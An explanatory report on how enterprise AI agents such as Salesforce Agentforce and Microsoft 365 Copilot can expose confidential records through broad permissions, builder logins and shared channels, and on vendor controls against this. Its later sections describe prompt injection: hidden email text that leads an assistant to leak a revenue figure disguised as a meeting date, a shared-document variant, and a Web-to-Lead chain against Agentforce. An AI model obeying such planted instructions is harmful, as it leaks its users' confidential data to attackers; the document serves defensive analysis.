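Attackers have used guest access heavily since 2025. Published accounts describe them querying the sites directly, without an agent, but the attackers exploited the same settings. In March 2026, Salesforce's *Protecting Your Data* described a campaign that scanned public sites with a modified version of Aura Inspector, a tool the security company Mandiant built to find exposed objects. The modified version could also extract the data. A *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, to its member firms named the group as ShinyHunters and warned that it was using the stolen data to defraud customers.

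ShinyHunters claimed to have breached between 300 and 400 companies, but nobody had independently verified that figure when Williams (2026) reported it in *Salesforce guest flaws fuel large-scale data harvesting*. Dutch security researchers have since opened their own investigation. *DIVD-2026-00005* (Plasmeijer, 2026) lists guest permissions, access to fields and records, and sharing rules among the settings companies should correct.

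The Hacker News' *One Attacker Has Scraped Both Salesforce and ServiceNow Portals Since 2025* (2026) describes a longer campaign, in which a single server collected records from both companies' customer portals for more than a year. Nitay Bachrach of Reco, the security company that found the campaign, explained the cause: "If the guest can read a record, so can anyone on the internet." The server had been running since at least March 2025 and sent over 560,000 requests to its busiest target, according to Heaton (2026), in *Your customer portal may be readable by strangers*. The request count doesn't show how many confidential records the attacker obtained.

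Salesforce likewise blames customers' settings, not a flaw in its platform. It recommends starting the guest profile from zero access and restoring only what the site needs. It considers blocking guest access to the site's public APIs the most effective single change, because the March attackers sent their queries through them. That change leaves any guest sharing rule in place, so the customer still has to correct it.

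Salesforce also advises companies to turn off self-registration if they don't need it. The attacker in the longer campaign looked for sites that let strangers create accounts, because a logged-in user can often see more than a guest. A new account holder might also pass an agent's emailed-code check, but in the order-lookup example they would still see only their own orders.

### What Salesforce's requirements prevent

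Salesforce sets requirements for custom actions that apply to developers who package software for its customers. Every action must run in a suitable flow context and check access to objects, fields and records. Developers must state whether an action is for employee or service agents, and whether it returns public data. If a service agent's action returns nonpublic data, it must also require a verified customer and return only data associated with that customer.

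| Failure | Would the requirements prevent it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employee agent's action ignores sharing | Yes | The action must check access to each record |
| A customer supplies the ID of someone else's record | Yes | The action must not accept record IDs from users |
| A verified customer types someone else's order number | Yes | The action searches only that customer's orders |
| The service agent's account can read every case | Only in actions limited to a verified customer | The ordinary record check uses the agent's own access |
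| A developer classifies confidential data as public | No | Public actions need no verification |
| A sharing rule gives an employee too much access | No | The action correctly applies a rule that is too broad |
| A guest sharing rule opens a confidential record | No | Visitors can read the record without the agent |
| An intruder controls the customer's email account | No | The intruder receives the code |

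The first three answers depend on the developer following the requirements, and the Makana tutorial shows how easily a builder can turn off the safeguards.

An emailed code proves only that whoever enters it can read the customer's email. Salesforce distinguishes this verification from authentication, meaning a proper login, and lets each company decide when to require a login. For less sensitive actions, it accepts an email address together with a private detail about the customer. That may be enough for a delivery date, but it would be a poor safeguard for HR or legal records, since a colleague or relative might know the detail.

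The requirements also limit what prompt injection can do to a service agent. Planted text might make the agent call the order lookup, but if the builder has protected the variable, the text can't change whose orders the action searches. An employee agent has no such limit, because its actions can use everything the employee may read. In September 2025, the security company Noma found a chain of vulnerabilities that began with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that turns public web form entries into sales leads. According to Kovala, the chain exposed data to third parties when Agentforce processed the compromised entries.

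## Microsoft 365 Copilot: files shared more widely than intended

Unlike Salesforce, where administrators write most of the rules that open records to other employees, Microsoft 365 leaves many sharing decisions to employees, who make them whenever they save a file in a shared folder or send someone a link. Most of the files are in SharePoint, where each team or project can have its own site, or in OneDrive, which holds each employee's own work files. Copilot searches both on behalf of the person asking. By mid-2026, over 30 million people had paid licences for it, about 6.75% of Microsoft 365's users (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*).

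### How Copilot finds a file

Microsoft builds an index of the text in each customer's SharePoint sites, including Word documents, presentations and PDFs. Copilot can search this index by meaning as well as by exact words. A personal index for each employee covers their mailbox and the files they have written, commented on or shared.

The company-wide index includes files that most employees aren't allowed to open. When Brenda asks about her goals, Copilot leaves out any file her account can't view. It can use every other file in the index, including files on sites she has never visited.

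Customers can't turn the index off. They can remove a SharePoint site from it, but this also removes the site from the ordinary search box, which uses the same index. Microsoft suggests this only for sensitive material such as payroll and HR files.

### How access widens

The broadest permission is access for a built-in group called "Everyone except external users". Someone may share a folder with this group just to avoid entering names one by one, but every employee can then open it. Setting a site's privacy to public also gives the whole company access. Copilot can use such files for any employee without further steps, as a Microsoft employee explained in the discussion below an event notice by Sarah_Gilbert (2025). Microsoft indexes new documents on shared sites daily, so Copilot might be able to quote a layoff plan the day after someone mistakenly saves it to a shared site.

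An organisation-wide link also lets any employee open a file, but Copilot won't use the file in its answers to an employee until that employee has used the link. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) describes a test with a Word document about an invented camera, the Bunsen BX7. The tester shared the document through such a link, signed in to a second account and asked Copilot about the camera. Copilot found nothing until the tester opened the link from the second account, after which it found the document and used it in an answer.

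A link to a layoff plan therefore exposes the plan through Copilot one person at a time, although a link in a busy team chat can reach many people. By default, these links never expire. Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links* (2026) announced that, from March 2026, administrators could set a time limit on them. The limit applies to an older link only when somebody next uses it.

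Files in SharePoint normally inherit their permissions from the folder and site that contain them. If someone shares one folder separately, it can get its own permissions, which administrators call broken inheritance. An HR director who later removes the sales team from the site may not realise that the team can still open that folder. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) lists broken inheritance among the common causes of oversharing. Another is a default sharing option that includes everyone, because people in a hurry accept the default.

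Access also accumulates as people change jobs. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* notes that employees who move to another department may keep permissions they have forgotten, and Copilot will still use them. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, gives the example of an analyst who can read a library of board papers because somebody gave a project group access to it three years ago.

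Some employees share files without meaning to. Microsoft has noticed that people don't always check a folder's permissions before uploading important files to it.

### Permission and the effort of searching

Microsoft says Copilot shows people only the company data they already have permission to view. If Copilot reveals a layoff plan to an employee who shouldn't see it, then the company's sharing permissions were too broad before it bought Copilot.

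Michael Bargury of Zenity thinks this overlooks how permissions worked in practice. He told John that companies had relied on "friction" to deter curious employees, and that agents don't get tired or frustrated. Redmond, who writes for Microsoft 365 administrators, similarly describes permissions before Copilot as "an unmanaged jungle" in which companies relied on obscurity for security.

The available tests support Microsoft's claim. In the camera test, Copilot didn't even use a file that the second account could have opened with one click. In tests for Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, Copilot could not summarise a file that the user wasn't allowed to open. The claim doesn't cover agents that colleagues build in Copilot Studio. These agents can work with someone else's login.

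However, Microsoft's own documentation also supports Bargury. *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a fictional company, Contoso Electronics, with a budgeting site that few employees know about. Because the site is obscure, its owner has never set proper permissions. Alex, a marketing specialist, asks Copilot about budgets and gets information from the site. Alex already had permission to view the site, but would probably never have found it without Copilot.

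Even without Copilot, an employee who typed "restructuring" into the ordinary search box could have found a badly shared layoff plan in seconds, because that search applies the same permissions to the same index. The plan was fairly safe because few people would have thought to look for it. Brenda didn't look for it either, and with ordinary search she would still have had to notice the file in a list of results, open it and read it.

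Microsoft and Bargury can therefore both be right, since permissions determine who can see a file and Copilot changes how likely they are to see it. Neither gives figures on how often employees came across such files before and after Copilot, so the size of the change is unknown. Microsoft evidently thinks the change matters. It calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot, and two of its remedies make files harder to find without changing permissions.

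### How common the problem is

Few named cases are public. Brenda and Contoso are fictional, and Bargury mentions "many cases" without naming a company. Companies have little reason to announce that an employee read the wrong HR file, so the shortage of named cases doesn't show that the problem is rare. With so few named cases, most of the evidence comes from surveys, and companies that sell software for managing Microsoft 365 paid for the two main ones.

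*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a September survey by Syskit of 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. About three-quarters had deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Copilot on their organisation's Microsoft 365 data. Only 43% of respondents said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions and oversharing beforehand. The others had done a partial review or none, though a partial review might still have covered the HR and legal sites.

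Syskit's questions about settings come closer to measuring exposure. In 41% of organisations, some SharePoint sites were open to all staff, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". But some sites should be open to all staff, and the percentages don't measure how many of these sites or files held confidential information. Respondents may also not know their own settings well. Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could give an auditor a complete access report within an hour.

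Syskit also asked whether organisations had suffered a security incident or data exposure in the past two years because of misconfigured settings or excessive access in Microsoft 365. In all, 39% confirmed at least one, and 90% either confirmed or suspected one. The question didn't mention AI, so incidents without it would also count, such as an employee emailing a public link to the wrong customer.

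CoreView's July survey mostly measures concern about Copilot. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it could expose confidential SharePoint data. Most respondents worked in North America, according to SecurityBrief US. CoreView's *2026 State of Microsoft 365 Security Report* (2026), which probably uses the same survey, gives a sample of 279 IT and security leaders.

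Published accounts disagree about what CoreView's 73% figure means. CoreView says 73% were concerned that AI was already surfacing sensitive information inside their organisations. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, says that 73% of the organisations that delayed deployment gave the possible exposure of confidential information as their reason. If Palmer is right, only about 48% of all respondents delayed for that reason (73% of the 66% that delayed), and the headline figure is too high. Both accounts describe concern about exposure and don't show whether anyone saw confidential files.

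A delay can also be short. Three-quarters of Syskit's respondents had at least piloted such a tool by September, and Redmond describes Copilot adoption as accelerating. Some companies probably postponed Copilot, cleaned up their sites and then introduced it.

A count of overshared confidential files at real companies would be better evidence. The closest is CoreView's analysis of 1.6 million Microsoft 365 users, which examined login security. It found, for example, that 87% of organisations had at least some administrators without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. That doesn't directly show whether employees can open confidential files they shouldn't see. Companies can measure their own exposure using Microsoft's reports, which list the sites and files open to large groups.

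### Narrowing access

The most reliable remedy is to stop the wrong people from opening the file at all. Since November 2026, administrators have been able to use Microsoft's SharePoint Admin Agent to list overshared sites in order of priority, according to Microsoft (2026). They can then ask each site's owner to review who has access. Owners are better placed than the IT department to know who needs a file, but many sites no longer have an owner. Nearly half of Syskit's respondents named ownerless sites, teams and groups as a key concern.

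Microsoft's tools can archive a site or make it read-only if nobody responds. Making it read-only prevents changes to the layoff plan, but presumably employees who could already read the plan still can, and so can Copilot on their behalf.

For urgent cases, Microsoft offers Restricted Access Control, which limits a whole site to a group the administrator chooses. Like a restriction rule in Salesforce, it overrides wider permissions. Suppose the administrator limits the restructuring site to six people in HR. Brenda can't open the plan even if somebody shared it with the whole company, and Copilot can't use it for her. The control also works on OneDrive.

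Administrators can also make new mistakes less likely. They can hide "Everyone except external users" from the list of people and groups that employees see when they share a file. They can make the default link work only for named people, or disable company-wide links on a sensitive site. Changing the default doesn't undo earlier sharing, so the company still has to clean up its existing sites.

### Restricting what Copilot may search

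A full clean-up can take months. Ke and Minasyan recommend identifying the riskiest sites and protecting them temporarily while their owners correct the permissions. Microsoft has two controls for this.

Restricted SharePoint Search limits Copilot and company-wide search to a list of up to 100 sites that the administrator has checked. In the Contoso example, the administrator leaves the budgeting site off the list, and Copilot stops using it to answer Alex's questions. Employees can still find files that colleagues shared with them directly, files they have worked on and files from sites they often visit, up to 2,000 items in total, so Copilot could still use the budget if Alex had recently opened it.

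The 100-entry list can cover more than 100 sites because a hub site, which links related sites together, counts as one entry however many sites are associated with it. An HR hub with eight associated sites uses one entry, but the administrator has to check the permissions of all nine sites.

Restricted Content Discovery takes the opposite approach and hides only the sites that an administrator selects. It suits companies that know where their sensitive files are. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that the change can take more than a week on a site with over 500,000 items. The control doesn't work on OneDrive, where an HR manager might well keep a draft list of dismissals. Microsoft also advises against hiding too many sites, because Copilot's answers get worse when it has less to search.

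Until the summer of 2026, Copilot could find a file on a hidden site if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft has been removing this exception and said in an updated notice (2026) that it expected to finish in late September. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) welcomes the change but doesn't expect a dramatic effect. That seems right, since an employee who recently opened a file already knows about it.

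Neither control changes who can open a file. An employee who has the file's address can still read it and, once it is open, ask Copilot in Word to summarise it. The controls restore some of the obscurity that used to protect badly shared files, which helps while the company corrects its permissions but is a poor substitute for doing so.

### Sensitivity labels and data loss prevention

A sensitivity label marks a file or email with a name such as "Highly Confidential". Bertram warns that the name alone doesn't stop Copilot from using the content. Either the label must also encrypt the file in a way that excludes Copilot, or a data loss prevention rule must block Copilot from processing files with that label.

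A label that encrypts a file also specifies what each user may do with it. According to Microsoft, Copilot can return the file's content only if the user has both the VIEW and EXTRACT rights. A company can therefore let employees read a document but withhold EXTRACT so that Copilot can't summarise it for them. Those employees also can't copy text from the document, which is inconvenient if they work on it every day. If the label gives an employee no rights, they can't open the file even if its SharePoint permissions would allow it.

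A data loss prevention rule causes less inconvenience because it stops Copilot from processing labelled content but still lets employees open and copy files as usual. The rule requires Microsoft's E5 licence or an add-on. Bertram notes that a company with Copilot and the cheaper E3 licence needs the add-on to use it.

Even with the rule in place, Copilot can still reveal that a file or email exists. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a test in which the tester sent a confidential email about a made-up "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Bertram lists citations and titles among the things that still leak. If Copilot cites "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" when answering Brenda about her goals, she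 learns a good deal from the title alone. Bertram also found that users can get round the rule by uploading the file directly into a prompt.

The following table supposes that the layoff plan is on a SharePoint site open to all staff and that Brenda has never opened it.

| Control | Brenda can open the plan | Copilot can use its text to answer her |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted Access Control, HR only | No | No |
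| Restricted SharePoint Search, site not on the list | Yes | No |
| Restricted Content Discovery on the site | Yes | No |
| "Highly Confidential" label with no encryption or rule | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypting label that gives Brenda VIEW but not EXTRACT | Yes | No |
| Encrypting label that gives Brenda no rights | No | No |
| Data loss prevention rule for the plan's label | Yes | No |

The last three controls depend on a person or software having labelled the plan. Microsoft's tests in May 2026 found that Copilot could read an unlabelled file even when it contained sensitive information that Microsoft's software can detect, such as account numbers. Microsoft plans to let customers exclude such files and emails from the answers of Cowork, one of its Copilot products. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated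 date. This detection works best on regular patterns, so a paragraph about a colleague's drinking would be much harder to catch than a bank account number.

### The fault in Copilot Chat

In early 2026, Copilot Chat ignored data loss prevention rules for some labelled emails. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros dates the first customer reports to 21 January. Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem, according to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. The fault was therefore active for at least 13 days before Microsoft announced it.

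The advisory described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which gave little indication that a security control had failed. It attracted little notice until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. TechInformed reports that the fix had reached most affected customers by 20 February.

Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. Microsoft didn't say in its public notices when the error entered the code or how many customers and emails it affected. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros criticised Microsoft's testing, since confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items and the folder would have been easy to check.

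Microsoft said Copilot had returned only emails the user had written, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. According to TahawulTech, England's National Health Service posted the advisory for its staff and told the BBC that any processed emails had stayed with their creators and no patient information had been exposed.

The fault could still have caused harm indirectly. For example, if an HR manager asked Copilot to draft an update for all staff, Copilot might have included details from a confidential draft about planned dismissals, and the manager might have sent the update without noticing them. No published account describes this happening, but the risk is one reason to keep a person's own confidential emails out of Copilot.

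The emails stayed private because mailbox permissions still worked. Companies also label SharePoint files that too many people can open, and the label may be the only thing keeping the contents of those files out of Copilot's answers. A similar fault affecting those files would let Copilot give Brenda the layoff plan. The administrator would see nothing wrong in the settings, because the label and the rule would both be in place.

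Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist, told The Stack that executives wrongly believe they have met their duty of care once they apply a label. Redmond was milder, saying that a software bug didn't make labels or data loss prevention bad. A company can accept both points and still use labels as a second barrier, provided it also corrects its permissions and tests the rule. The Project Bunny test takes a few minutes, and an administrator could repeat it regularly with a harmless email in each folder and a file in SharePoint.

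### Other companies' connectors

Employees can also connect other AI products to SharePoint. In May 2026, Microsoft tested three competitors, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, by asking each to summarise particular files. All three respected basic SharePoint permissions and could not read files that the user could not open. However, ChatGPT and Gemini connectors that store their own copies of files apply the permissions that were in force when the files were last copied, so an employee who has just lost access to a file might still get answers based on it.

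All three products read a labelled file that a data loss prevention rule blocked for Copilot. Microsoft counts this as a failure to honour the policy, but the rule it tested was meant to block Copilot, so the result is to be expected. Still, a company can't rely on its Copilot rules to protect files from other products.

The connectors generally didn't decrypt protected files, although Claude showed a preview of one in one test. But when a user had a protected workbook open in Excel, the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins summarised it even though the label withheld the EXTRACT right. Microsoft sells Copilot in competition with all three products and uses the paper to argue for keeping data inside Microsoft 365, so a company considering one of them should repeat the tests with its own labels.

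## Copilot Studio and shared channels: agents that answer with someone else's access

Copilot searches with the permissions of the person asking, so correcting those permissions protects a file. This is not enough when an employee has built an agent in Copilot Studio, because they may have connected it to company data with their own login. It is also not enough in a group chat, where people other than the asker read the answer.

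### Microsoft's help-desk agent

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described ten mistakes they often find in agents built with low-code tools. In their opening example, an imaginary help desk, a support employee builds an agent with simple instructions and connects it to a company database so it can look up customer information. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. Expecting only colleagues to use the agent, the employee doesn't require users to sign in. The security team gets no alert, and nobody reviews the agent before it goes live.

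Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten mistakes but doesn't say which ones. The most dangerous combination for confidential records is the builder's credentials, broad sharing and missing authentication. The credentials determine what the agent can read, and sharing determines who can ask it questions. Authentication identifies the person asking. Without it, the agent can't search with that person's permissions and needs fixed credentials. Microsoft doesn't say which credentials the help-desk agent uses, but a builder in a hurry would probably use their own.

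Suppose the builder's account can also open staff requests, including one from a colleague who needs a special chair after back surgery. Sharing the agent only with two teammates who can already open those requests reveals nothing new. But if the builder shares it with the whole company, any employee who asks about furniture orders might learn about the surgery. If sign-in is turned off, anyone with the link might learn about it too.

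Requiring sign-in would keep strangers out, but every employee would still search with the builder's access. Sharing the agent with fewer people would reduce the number who could see the request. The agent would follow the permissions on the request itself only if it used each user's own login, which also requires sign-in.

A builder's login can also expose records in another system after that system's permissions have been fixed. At the invented company in the Salesforce example, only four people, two of them administrators, can open Dana's final warning once the settings are corrected. If one of those administrators builds a Copilot Studio agent that searches Salesforce with their own login and shares it with the sales team, Marek can get the warning from the agent. Salesforce allows this because it checks the administrator's permissions rather than Marek's.

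Obsidian Security's *Maker Mode Security* (2026) gives the example of an IT administrator who builds an agent for HR lookups and then leaves the company. Obsidian says the agent keeps running on the administrator's login even after the company disables the account. The paper cites no test of this, and Microsoft says only that an agent without an owner might continue to access data.

### Whose login a new tool uses

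Obsidian, which sells software for monitoring agents, says the builder's login is the default in Copilot Studio. Microsoft's February article contradicts itself on this point. It says builders may use their own login because it is "the default setting of certain tools", but then says tools use the end user's login by default.

The answer depends on the kind of tool. Connectors link an agent to services such as SharePoint and Salesforce. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* says they require the user's login unless the builder changes the setting. An older version of Microsoft's instructions gives the same default, so Obsidian's claim was wrong for connectors when it published the article in May 2026.

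The claim was right for event triggers, which start an agent when, for example, a new email arrives. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* states that a trigger can use only the builder's login. But according to itelio, which republishes Microsoft's product notices, triggers that run with the end user's login were due in public preview on 30 July 2026. Older triggers still work as before.

| Kind of tool | Login it uses |
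|---|---|
| Connector | The user's by default; the builder can switch to their own |
| Event trigger, before the July 2026 preview | The builder's only |
| Event trigger, from the July 2026 preview | The user's login becomes possible for new triggers |
| Flow | The builder can configure it to use the user's |
| Flow where the company manages its own encryption keys | A fixed connection |
| MCP tool | The user's, under the general default Microsoft gave in February 2026 |

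The entries for flows come from Microsoft's *Create an agent flow as a tool*, which doesn't give a general default. For MCP tools, a builder's account on the blog It Ain't Boring (2025) fits Microsoft's general statement. The builder's first attempt to connect an MCP tool used end-user credentials and produced repeated login prompts, even though the connection appeared to be working. Switching to the builder's credentials solved the problem.

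A safe default doesn't help much if builders have good reasons to change it. In January 2026, Duffy (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum how to let colleagues without ServiceNow accounts get ServiceNow data from an agent. Duffy had read-only access and wanted the agent to use it for everyone. A coworker who had already faced the same problem pointed Duffy to the setting for the builder's credentials. Read-only access prevents colleagues from changing records through the agent, but it doesn't limit what they can learn from the records.

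Microsoft recommends using the builder's login only for low-risk tasks, such as finding a support team's phone number, and using the user's login when only certain people may see the data. Some places a company might publish an agent, including a mobile app, don't support user logins for tools. A builder who wants an agent there has to use a fixed login or leave out the confidential data.

### Microsoft's controls on builders' logins

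Microsoft lets administrators forbid builders' credentials throughout an environment, which is a workspace with its own agents and rules. Once this control is on, every tool in every existing agent there immediately requires the user's login, according to Microsoft. Duffy's colleagues would then get nothing from ServiceNow, and agents that run unattended would fail, which is presumably why the control is off by default.

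The control's release has slipped repeatedly. Microsoft first planned a preview for August 2025 and the full release for that autumn, according to a notice copied by itelio. HANDS ON tek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* reproduces a notice that dates the full release to 19 September. Another itelio copy gives 30 October, and the latest gives 25 August 2026. In early July, Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026) still listed the control as in development, with an August target.

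A second control stops builders from sharing agents that depend on unsafe logins, including the builder's own. It checks an agent during design, at publication and when the builder shares it. Microsoft's notice on itelio listed the public preview for 24 July 2026, and the Microsoft 365 Roadmap listed the full release for September. This control suits companies better than a complete ban because builders can still test agents with their own logins. If the help-desk agent used its builder's login, the control would stop the builder from sharing it.

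The target dates for both controls have passed. Microsoft's documentation gives instructions for the complete ban. After so many delays, though, an administrator should check that the setting is available and turned on before relying on it.

Administrators can deal with the help-desk agent's other faults separately. One setting lets them require a Microsoft sign-in for the agents in an environment. Itelio's copy of the notice gives December 2025 as the setting's full release date. Another setting limits who can share agents with the whole company from Copilot Studio lite, a simpler version of the product. By default, all users can do so, according to itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite*.

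A company that leaves these settings alone relies mainly on the default for connectors and on Copilot Studio's warnings. Builders see a warning when they choose their own credentials or turn off authentication, but they can continue anyway. Microsoft also provides ready-made searches that list published agents using their builders' logins, probably the quickest way for a security team to find them.

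### Employee-built agents with access to HR data

A survey from September 2026 suggests that many employees have built agents that can read HR records. Clutch, a directory of business service firms, ran the survey itself and questioned over 1,100 full-time workers (Tilo, 2026, *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*). Of these, 64% had tried to build an agent and 95% of those who tried had succeeded, which is about 61% of the sample, or roughly 670 people. Among the successful builders, 91% said their agents had access to company data.

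The survey also found that 49% had agents with access to employee or HR data. Tilo's article doesn't make clear whether this means 49% of all successful builders or only of those whose agents had company data. The first would be about 30% of everyone surveyed, and the second about 27%.

Both proportions are large, but neither measures exposure. An HR officer who builds a private agent to summarise her own files counts the same as a support worker who shares an HR search agent with the whole company. The published results don't show how many builders shared their agents or whose logins the agents used. The survey may also have defined "agent" loosely, since it seems unlikely that three in five full-time workers have built the kind Microsoft describes. The most common use was writing, editing or summarising content.

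Forty-nine percent of employees said an agent had sent something it shouldn't have, such as an email. This is closer to a disclosure, but the message could have been a clumsy reply to the right person. Seventy-four percent said they knew exactly what data their agents could access. Clutch doubts this, because an agent connected to several systems may have more access than its builder realises.

### The finance chief's agent

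Having the agent use each person's own login solves the help-desk problem only if nobody else reads the answer. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for online identity, describes a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a group chat channel. The agent uses the officer's access, which includes salary data, so it may disclose salaries to channel members who have no right to see them.

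The foundation presented this scenario as hypothetical. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, attributes a fuller version to the foundation's paper. A junior analyst asks, "What's our Q3 compensation budget?" The agent searches budget spreadsheets, compensation plans and executive salary schedules, then posts a reply that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel. Kolhe added the analyst and the dialogue. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells access-control software, and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

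The OpenID Foundation traces the difficulty to OAuth, a standard that lets an application use part of a person's access to another service. OAuth is designed for an application working for one person, and it has no standard way to work out which permissions all members of a channel have in common.

If the agent used the analyst's login to answer the analyst, it couldn't retrieve the salary schedule. But if the finance chief asked the same question in the same channel, the agent would correctly use the chief's login, and the analyst could still read the answer.

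### The intersection rule

The proposed solution is to let the agent use a document only if everyone who will read the answer may open that document. As a formula:

```
Open(u)  = the set of documents that user u may open
u1...un  = everyone who will read the answer

Allowed  = Open(u1) ∩ Open(u2) ∩ ... ∩ Open(un)
```

The symbol ∩ means intersection, the documents that two sets have in common. Adding a reader can shrink the allowed set but never enlarge it.

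Suppose the channel has three members, the finance chief, an HR manager and the junior analyst, and the company has ten documents.

| Document | Finance chief | HR manager | Junior analyst | Allowed for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Holiday calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Expenses policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Department budgets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Third-quarter pay budget | Yes | Yes | No | No |
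| 5. Executive salaries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Pay bands | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 7. Sales forecast | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 8. Board paper on an acquisition | Yes | No | No | No |
| 9. Disciplinary notes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 10. Analyst's draft model | No | No | Yes | No |

```
Open(finance chief)  = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}
Open(HR manager)     = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9}
Open(junior analyst) = {1, 2, 3, 7, 10}

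Allowed              = {1, 2, 3}
```

With the finance chief's login, the agent can use eight documents, including the executive salaries, to answer the analyst. With the analyst's login, it can use five. That keeps the salaries out of the answer, but the agent could still quote the sales forecast in front of the HR manager, who isn't allowed to open it. Under the intersection rule, the agent can use three documents. It can report the department budgets, but not the pay budget the analyst asked for. If the analyst leaves the channel, the agent can use six documents and answer the question.

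Kolhe wants the system to determine this set before the agent searches, and to give the agent a temporary credential that opens only that set. The salary file then never reaches the language model. A data loss prevention rule, by contrast, checks an answer that may already contain the salary. Searching only the allowed set also prevents the agent from mentioning a file it can't quote, which Copilot did in the Project Bunny test.

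The OpenID Foundation agrees that finer-grained permissions could help but warns that they are complex to implement. The agent needs an up-to-date list of the channel's members and has to match each member to an account in every system it searches. Microsoft's products may now allow a simpler approach. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, from November 2026, describes agents with their own Microsoft 365 accounts, which can join Teams with limited permissions. An administrator could give such an account access to only the three shared documents, but would have to revise that access whenever the channel's membership changed.

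### Hidden instructions in an email

In *Position* (2025), Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues argue for applying the same rule to everyone involved in an interaction with an AI system, an approach they call participant-aware access control. Their main demonstration involves an email assistant and a deliberate attack.

Bob sends Alice an email suggesting a meeting. In text that Alice can't see, he tells her AI assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply. It searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and writes a friendly message suggesting 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it, and Bob now knows the revenue.

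Alice was allowed to open every document the assistant used, so checking only her permissions would not have stopped the attack. Her review of the draft didn't stop it either, because the secret looked like an ordinary date. A filter that scans outgoing messages for revenue figures would probably miss it for the same reason. Bhatt and colleagues say the attack also gets past CaMeL, a defence that fixes the assistant's sequence of steps before it reads untrusted text, because Alice had asked the assistant to look up information and draft a reply.

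They describe a similar attack on shared documents. Bob hides an instruction in a report he is writing with Alice. When Alice asks the assistant to improve the text, it takes a detail from files that only she can open and disguises it in a sentence that Bob later reads.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude from these examples that defences that detect attacks only some of the time aren't enough, and that systems need a fixed check on permissions. The examples show how a leak can happen, but the paper gives no figures on how often the attack succeeds against real products. Its case for the rule doesn't depend on those figures, because if the assistant can use only documents that both Alice and Bob may open, Bob's instruction can't retrieve anything he couldn't have read himself.

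People often write emails to tell recipients something they don't know, so Alice may have a good reason to give Bob a figure from a file he can't open. Bhatt and colleagues therefore make an exception when Alice reviews drafts, letting the assistant use such a file if she explicitly agrees. The finished draft did not make her suspicious, but a request to use the Project X accounts in a reply about a meeting probably would. When the assistant sends emails without review, it must leave the file out.

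Consent works less well in the finance chief's channel, because the finance chief may be allowed to read the chief executive's salary but not to disclose it. A system that accepts consent from anyone who can open a file lets every reader authorize sharing it.

### Models trained on company documents

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own documents. Anything the model learns from a confidential document becomes part of the model. If the training material includes HR's pay policies, an employee outside HR might get the model to repeat or paraphrase them without any search.

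Bhatt and colleagues consider several ways to prevent this and find them all inadequate. Removing names and account numbers from the training material doesn't remove a confidential policy. Differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single record can affect a model, protects individual records better than it protects a large body of related documents. Extending that protection to a whole department's files would make the model much less useful.

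Under their rule, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they have access to every document in its training material. The company therefore has to choose a set of documents and a group of people who can each open all of them, an arrangement mathematicians call a biclique.

With the ten documents above, the company could train a model on documents 1 to 3 and give it to all three people. It could also train one on documents 1 to 6, but then only the finance chief and the HR manager could use it. Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the largest product of people and documents:

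```
3 people x 3 documents =  9
2 people x 6 documents = 12
1 person x 8 documents =  8   (the finance chief alone)
```

The second option scores highest, but it leaves the analyst without a model. The company can avoid this by setting a minimum number of people, or by naming the users first and training only on documents they can all open.

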